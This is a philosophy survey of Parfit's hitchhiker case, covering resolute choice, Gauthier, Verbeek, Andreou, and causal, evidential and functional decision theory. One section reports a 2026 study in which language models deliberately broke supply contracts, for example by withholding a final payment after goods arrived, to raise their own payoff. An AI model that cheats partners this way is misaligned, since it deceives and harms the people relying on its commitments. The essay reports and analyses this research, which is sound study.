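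The traveller has even more to be relieved about, since paying the driver is much better than a night in the desert. But Irene's jaw is not wired, and the traveller is no longer in the desert. If he compares paying only with what he can still do, keeping the money is better. To favour paying, he has to compare it with a night in the desert, which can no longer happen, and separability rules out that comparison. So this answer explains how a resolute person might see her situation, but it will not persuade someone who accepts separability. Gauthier's rule for assurances relies on a similar comparison.

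### Does success justify a way of choosing?

McClennen and Gauthier both recommend their ways of choosing because people who follow them do better. Bruno Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007), argues that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a way of planning is rational.

Verbeek starts from an objection by the philosopher David Velleman. If we choose a theory of rational choice because it will bring success, we are already relying on one, so the argument is circular. Verbeek thinks this is too quick, because a pragmatist would deny that accepting such a theory means believing something true. But he accepts Velleman's comparison between action and belief. A good method may produce a false belief, and a bad method may produce a true one. In the same way, a rational way of planning may fail. Verbeek concludes that a rational planner needs a justified belief that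 her method will succeed, but that success alone does not prove the method right.

He then describes three people whose preferences reverse in the same way as in McClennen's tree, and argues that each should plan differently.

The first wants to minimise her greatest possible regret. She must choose between three lotteries whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs. Lottery A pays $5, $2 or $10, lottery B pays $10, $5 or $1, and lottery C pays $0, $10 or $4. Her regret is the difference between her prize and the largest prize any available lottery pays for the same event. With all three available, her greatest possible regret is 8 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C, so she prefers A. But if she has to give up B before choosing between A and C, the figures become 8 for A and 6 for C, so she prefers C. Verbeek thinks she should be resolute and stick with A, because a person who cares about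 regret cares about the options she has passed up.

The second person is tempted to try a highly addictive drug once and then stop. He should be sophisticated and not try it, since he will probably lack the willpower to stop. The third is Mark, a boy who finds girls disgusting and has noticed that slightly older boys don't. He could avoid this change by going to an all-male military boarding school. Verbeek thinks he should be myopic and let it happen, because his values will change as he grows up and he has no good reason to prevent it.

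These cases show that a pattern of preferences alone does not determine how someone should plan. They are weaker objections to McClennen than they might seem, because he had already set aside people whose will is overpowered, such as the addict. Verbeek also reports that McClennen claims resolute choice is superior only when the earlier and later selves can agree on what is best, which Mark's cannot. The traveller has no craving, and his values don't change on the way home. Verbeek's general point that a traveller who plans to pay will do better than one who doesn't does apply to him, but this alone does not prove that paying is rational.

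In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022), Chrisoula Andreou surveys the arguments that a rational person can stick to a plan that conflicts with her current preferences. She thinks these arguments suggest that paying to bind oneself may be "a needlessly roundabout route". If rational people can be resolute, they need binding devices only to make up for irrational lapses. She also points out that a suitable device may be hard to find or set up; a procrastinator, for example, may put off arranging one.

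Andreou also questions the contrast Gauthier relied on between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating. In her view, the two will not give conflicting answers if one judges both as wholes, or both moment by moment. The traveller's promise, ride and payment make up a better whole than a night in the desert. At the moment of payment, keeping the money is better for him, and so is a way of deliberating that lets him keep it. The disagreement with Parfit would then be about whether a theory of rationality should evaluate wholes or moments.

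In her Stanford Encyclopedia entry, revised in 2025, Andreou still calls it "a big if" whether Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen are on the right track. She contrasts Kavka's toxin puzzle with a case by Warren Quinn, in which a man earns $10,000 each time he permanently turns up an electric current through his body by an amount too small to feel. Most philosophers agree that he should stop before the pain becomes terrible, but there is no such agreement that one should drink the toxin. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that cases like Quinn's may not require resoluteness, because one may only need to pass up what is best at the moment often enough, without following any particular plan. This is of little use to the traveller, who has only one payment to make.

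### A test with language models

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, use resolute choice to argue that keeping a contract can be rational even if nobody enforces it. They prove this for a simple game in which one party decides whether to accept a contract and the other then decides whether to honour it. In the desert, the driver accepts and the traveller honours. The theorem has three conditions:

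1. Both parties prefer a contract that both keep to having no contract.
2. The party who accepts would be worse off being exploited than having no contract.
3. That party knows the other's plan before deciding whether to accept.

Under these conditions a resolute traveller plans to pay and then pays, because a plan to cheat would make the driver refuse the ride. Sajja and colleagues note that the third condition may hold if the driver has evidence of the traveller's past conduct, or if both are AI systems and one can simulate the other.

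The second condition limits the result. Suppose the trip costs the driver $20, and the traveller has offered $100 but plans to pay only $30. A driver who sees this still makes $10 and may accept. The traveller then does better by planning to pay $30 than by planning to pay what he promised. Resolute choice rules out cheating that would make the driver refuse, but not this milder kind. A second theorem covers cases in which either party might cheat, where the best plan is to comply only if the other party does.

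The researchers also built ContractSim, a set of simulations in which language models negotiate and carry out supply contracts. In the main version, a customer makes payments and a caterer delivers meals over eleven weeks. To study whether the models keep their contracts, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with programs that followed fixed strategies, such as keeping the contract as long as the partner did.

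Against this cooperative program, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment after all the goods had arrived, much as Parfit's traveller would. It earned 366 on average, compared with 344 for a customer program that kept its contracts. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 93.6 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

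The original instructions told the models to maximise their own utility. When the researchers also told them not to break a contract first, or gave them incentives such as the prospect of dealing with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The models usually earned less as a result.

Sajja and colleagues interpret the high rates as a failure to make the rational commitments that would secure the gains from trade. But the experiment does not meet the third condition of their theorem. The contracts were already in force and the cooperative program could not detect what a model was planning, so a model did not lose the deal if it planned to withhold the last payment. It was in the position of a traveller whose driver cannot read him, and whose best plan may be to cheat.

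## How causal and evidential decision theory judge the case, 2009 to 2026

Yudkowsky's blog post *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) turned Parfit's case into a matter of life and death. In this version, the traveller is running out of water when a driver pulls up. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is extremely good at reading tiny facial expressions. He asks whether the traveller will give him $100 from a cash machine once they reach town. Both men are perfectly selfish and rational. The traveller says yes, but Ekman sees that he is lying and drives off.

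Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on artificial intelligence, wanted a theory of choice that a machine able to rewrite itself would have no reason to abandon. He used Parfit's case, originally a test of the Self-interest Theory, against causal decision theory (CDT). In his version the traveller's lies fail because the driver is skilled at detecting them, not because the traveller blushes, so one can ask how accurate the driver has to be. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assume that dying is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000, that the payment is $1,000, and that the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy.

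### The choice in town

Suppose the driver has brought the traveller to town. Paying now would cost the traveller $1,000, and refusing would cost him nothing. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their expected effects, and nothing he does in town can put him back in the desert. According to CDT, he should therefore refuse to pay.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends refusing to pay, because it takes account of everything the traveller already knows, and he knows that he is in town. Refusing would be evidence that the driver had left him behind only if he didn't yet know whether this had happened. Since he does know, paying would be evidence only that he was $1,000 poorer. This verdict is more surprising than the causal one, because people who would pay mostly get rescued and people who would refuse mostly die, which might make paying seem like good news.

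Yudkowsky and Soares write the two theories as formulas in which x is what the agent has observed, a is an act, and V is the value of the outcome.

- EDT: choose the act with the highest E(V | x, a), the expected value given the observation and the act.
- CDT: choose the act with the highest E(V | x, do(a)), where do(a) means changing the act and whatever it causes, and leaving everything else as it was.

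In town, x includes the traveller's arrival. Both formulas therefore give no weight to his dying in the desert, whichever act he considers.

A traveller who is already certain that he will pay is a technical exception. EDT cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain not to do, so he would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that beliefs this extreme could lead a follower of EDT to do anything, so the exception is no argument for paying.

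### Closed boxes and transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, illustrates how EDT's verdict depends on what the agent knows. A transparent box A contains $1,000, and a closed box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B.

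EDT recommends taking one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is in B. The expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The expected value of taking both is (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000), or $11,000. CDT recommends taking both, because the agent can't affect what is already in B. Whatever the chance that B is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

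In a variant with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent does see both full, taking only one is no longer evidence about what B contains, because she can see the million. EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the transparent Newcomb problem is the same problem as Parfit's Hitchhiker. In each case someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the agent will later give up $1,000, and the agent chooses after receiving the benefit. Yet some philosophers feel that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this difference comes from the framing, since one story makes the money vivid and the other makes death vivid, and cheating a rescuer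 is also a betrayal. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That weakens both the intuition against taking one box and the intuition in favour of paying, which may have been a moral one all along.

### The choice before the ride

The comparison looks very different when the traveller is still in the desert. Suppose that the driver is equally good at recognising true and false answers, and that a traveller who would refuse to pay still says he will.

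- Someone who would pay gets the ride 99 times in 100. His expected result is (0.99 × −$1,000) + (0.01 × −$1,000,000), or −$10,990.
- Someone who would refuse gets a free ride once in 100 times. His expected result is (0.01 × 0) + (0.99 × −$1,000,000), or −$990,000.

Being a payer would still be better if the driver were much less accurate than this. If her accuracy is a, being a payer is better when 1,000a + 1,000,000(1 − a) is less than 1,000,000a, which is true once a exceeds about 50.03 per cent. With the milder values used earlier for Parfit's own story (10 for a free ride, 8 for a paid one and 0 for a night in the desert), she would have to be right about 56 per cent of the time. Higher stakes make it worthwhile to be trustworthy even if the driver is barely better than chance, but they make no difference to the choice in town.

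A traveller who follows either theory would therefore want to bind himself to pay. If the device were perfectly reliable and the driver read him after he had used it, he should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for it. The theories can disagree when the prediction comes before the binding. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. A follower of CDT then has no reason to bind herself, because she can no longer influence the prediction. A follower of EDT still does, provided she has not yet seen the boxes, because binding herself would be good news about what they contain. Similarly, if the driver had somehow decided before the traveller could bind himself, only EDT would recommend buying the device.

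### Why a binding device does not make paying rational

Buying the device in the desert helps the traveller because it persuades the driver to take him, but paying in town brings him no such benefit. An unbound traveller who has somehow reached town still compares −$1,000 with 0, while a bound traveller makes no comparison. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes binding as turning one's later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. A rational agent in Newcomb's problem might then end up taking one box without having rationally *decided* to take it.

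Meacham distinguishes having an extra act that leads straight to the end of a plan from having the resolve to carry out whatever one has planned. Only the extra act can help someone who follows CDT or EDT throughout. If he planned to pay and then paid out of resolve, he would no longer be following the theory. McClennen's resolute traveller can pay only because he rejects the rule both theories apply once he is in town.

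Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to separate binding from paying in this way. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. They add that the correct theory of choice should support its own use, whereas under CDT it is rational to stop using CDT for future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time in this way. Parfit took much the same position when he said it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

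Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered a different defence in 2004, which Meacham discusses. In one of their examples, which involves no prediction, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time at ever shorter intervals. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she loses 10 by being expelled from Eden. Whatever she does about the others, she gains by accepting each piece, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number, she would keep those pieces and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that the theory is not at fault, and that people lose in this situation because they can't bind themselves.

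Meacham replies that adding a binding device changes the problem. Omniscience would also be useful, but nobody excuses a theory's bad results because omniscient people would avoid them. The excuse might work if no rule could do better without binding, but some rules can. Meacham describes one, *cohesive decision theory*, on which an agent should find the complete strategy that had the highest expected value given her initial beliefs and values, and then follow it. In the desert case, a strategy that includes paying is worth −$10,990 and one that includes refusing is worth −$990,000, so on this theory the traveller should pay even though nothing forces him to.

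### Does the driver reward irrationality?

When critics object that followers of CDT do badly, its defenders' standard answer is that some situations reward irrationality. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whom Meacham quotes, say that when a skilled predictor rewards predictable irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, the traveller who dies in the desert made no mistake. He was unlucky to meet someone who helps only irrational people.

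Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's predictor rewards a bad theory, because she responds to what an agent will do and not to how the agent decides. They contrast her with an imagined predictor who does reward a bad theory, by rewarding only people who follow a rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The driver is like Newcomb's predictor. She will take any traveller who would pay, whether out of honesty, stubbornness or a mistaken theory, and leave the rest behind. Anyone who calls this a reward for irrationality has already assumed that paying is irrational.

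That reply is fair, but it shows only that the defence can't stand alone, not that doing better is a sign of being rational. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that it is not obvious who does better. Out of a hundred payers, about 99 reach town, compared with about one out of a hundred refusers. That refuser is $1,000 richer than any of the payers, but the other refusers are dead. Refusing is better if one compares only people who face the same choice, but being a payer is far better if one also counts how people came to face it. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, similarly distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions, as McClennen had when he wrote about Gauthier.

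Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the disagreement as a question of experimental design. If the experimenter varies the act and holds fixed everything it doesn't cause, refusing to pay leaves the hitchhiker $1,000 better off. If the experimenter varies the theory people follow, those whose theory tells them to pay do better, because the driver treats them differently. Greene prefers to vary the theory, and he classes Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham as putting success first. Both experiments are legitimate, but their results don't settle which one measures rationality.

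Which people do best also depends on the case. In what Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the closed box only if she finds that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the new problem, but people who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000 and the rest get $1,001,000. A reader of the post objected that people reward trustworthiness all the time, whereas such demons are rare. That is a sensible reason to want to be trustworthy in the actual world, but it does not by itself give the hitchhiker a reason to pay after the ride.

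Schwarz also suggests that someone who wants to build a successful agent could keep CDT and make the agent care about other people. A traveller who minds cheating his rescuer more than losing $1,000 would pay even if he followed CDT. The driver could see this and would give him the ride. This may well be how most actual hitchhikers get their rides, but like MacIntosh's remedy, it changes the traveller's aims.

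### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their own theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT), on which paying is rational. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one working calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. FDT does not treat every correlation this way. If a lesion caused both a love of smoking and cancer, FDT would give no reason to avoid smoking, because the lesion would not be predicting anyone's decision.

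The Alignment Forum entry explains that while the traveller talks to the driver in the desert, he is using a model of how he will decide in town. This model is the second calculator. If his decision procedure results in paying, the model predicts this and he can truthfully say that he will pay. If it results in refusing, the driver can tell from his face that he won't.

In the notation above, FDT chooses the act with the highest E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)). The observation x is only an input to the procedure, whereas CDT and EDT also use it to rule out every outcome that conflicts with it. So a traveller who follows FDT doesn't treat his rescue as settled when he considers what would happen if his procedure told him to refuse. He compares −$10,990 with −$990,000, as he would have in the desert, and pays.

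A traveller already standing at a cash machine would be odd to give weight to dying in the desert. Schwarz thinks FDT's recommendations in such cases are insane, though he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. In another of his examples, FDT's verdict is harder to accept than in the desert case. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he values being alive. FDT therefore tells him to have children, although he already exists, just as the traveller is already in town. But the father, unlike the driver, never predicted what his son would do. One could therefore think it rational to pay the driver because she read the traveller's intentions, and still reject FDT for the wider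 class of cases in which people merely reason alike.

FDT also has an unsolved technical problem. It needs a way to work out what would follow if a procedure that outputs "pay" for a given input had output "refuse" instead, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 being a different number. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. Schwarz adds that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption of this kind. The problem is less pressing in the desert case, because we are told how the driver responds to each disposition, and Meacham's rule reaches the same verdict without supposing anything impossible.

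Some philosophers think there is no real conflict, because theories like FDT evaluate policies whereas CDT and EDT evaluate acts. Paying would then belong to the best policy and still be the wrong act. *Coherent Care*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against this reconciliation. The reconciliation would also not satisfy Gauthier, who wanted to show that the act of paying is itself rational.

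### Five theories and three cases

The theories on which the traveller should pay disagree about some other cases. In one, the driver wants payment merely for trying to reach town, and an attempt with a four in five chance of success has failed. On the milder values, the traveller ends up with −2 if he pays, but would have had 0 if he had promised nothing. The table also covers the transparent Newcomb problem with both boxes full, where the agent has given no assurance to anyone. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the theory's rule.

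| Theory | Parfit's desert | Failed attempt | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse | Refuse* | Take both |
| EDT | Refuse | Refuse* | Take both |
| Gauthier (1994) | Pay* | Refuse* | Open |
| McClennen | Pay* | Pay* | Take one only if she had planned to* |
| FDT | Pay | Pay* | Take one |

After the failed attempt, CDT and EDT again compare keeping the promise at a loss with refusing at no loss. Gauthier's rule also permits the traveller to refuse, unless one of the traveller's wider policies covers the promise. In a footnote, Gauthier left open a similar case in which someone gets the benefit he expected from a commitment, but an unforeseen side effect leaves him worse off overall. Gauthier thought his account of policies could deal with this case, but he put off the discussion.

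McClennen's traveller pays after a failure because he allowed for that possibility when he made his plan. If he had never considered it, he may think again. Under functional decision theory (FDT), he should also pay, because a traveller who would pay whatever happened could expect (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × −2), or 6, while one who would refuse after a failure would get no attempt and so 0.

Yudkowsky's 2009 post contains a purer example of paying after bad luck. A perfectly honest being tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the being gives you $1,000,000 if it predicted that you would have paid $1,000 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the being asks you for the $1,000. Before the toss, being someone who pays was worth $499,500 on average. Yudkowsky thought that you should pay, but he admitted that his theory at the time did not explain why, since you already know that you won't get the million.

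Gauthier and McClennen differ from FDT in the case of the transparent boxes. McClennen's rule applies to plans an agent has already adopted. If she decided before the prediction to take one box, she should now do so, but if she has only just come across the two full boxes, she has no plan to carry out.

Gauthier's 1994 article gives grounds both for taking two boxes and for taking one. His rule requires only that an agent's acts be compatible with her commitments, and here she has none, so she could take both. But he defends the rule by judging ways of deliberating by their whole effect, and one that led to taking one box would get her the million. Yudkowsky and Soares list the article among the forerunners of FDT. Gauthier also wrote about Newcomb's problem in *In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor* (1989), but in 1994 he says that his argument sometimes departs significantly from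 his earlier papers, so a verdict from 1989 need not carry over. The desert and the transparent boxes are therefore the same problem for CDT, EDT and FDT, but may not be for a theory on which the traveller should pay *because* he gave his word or made a plan.
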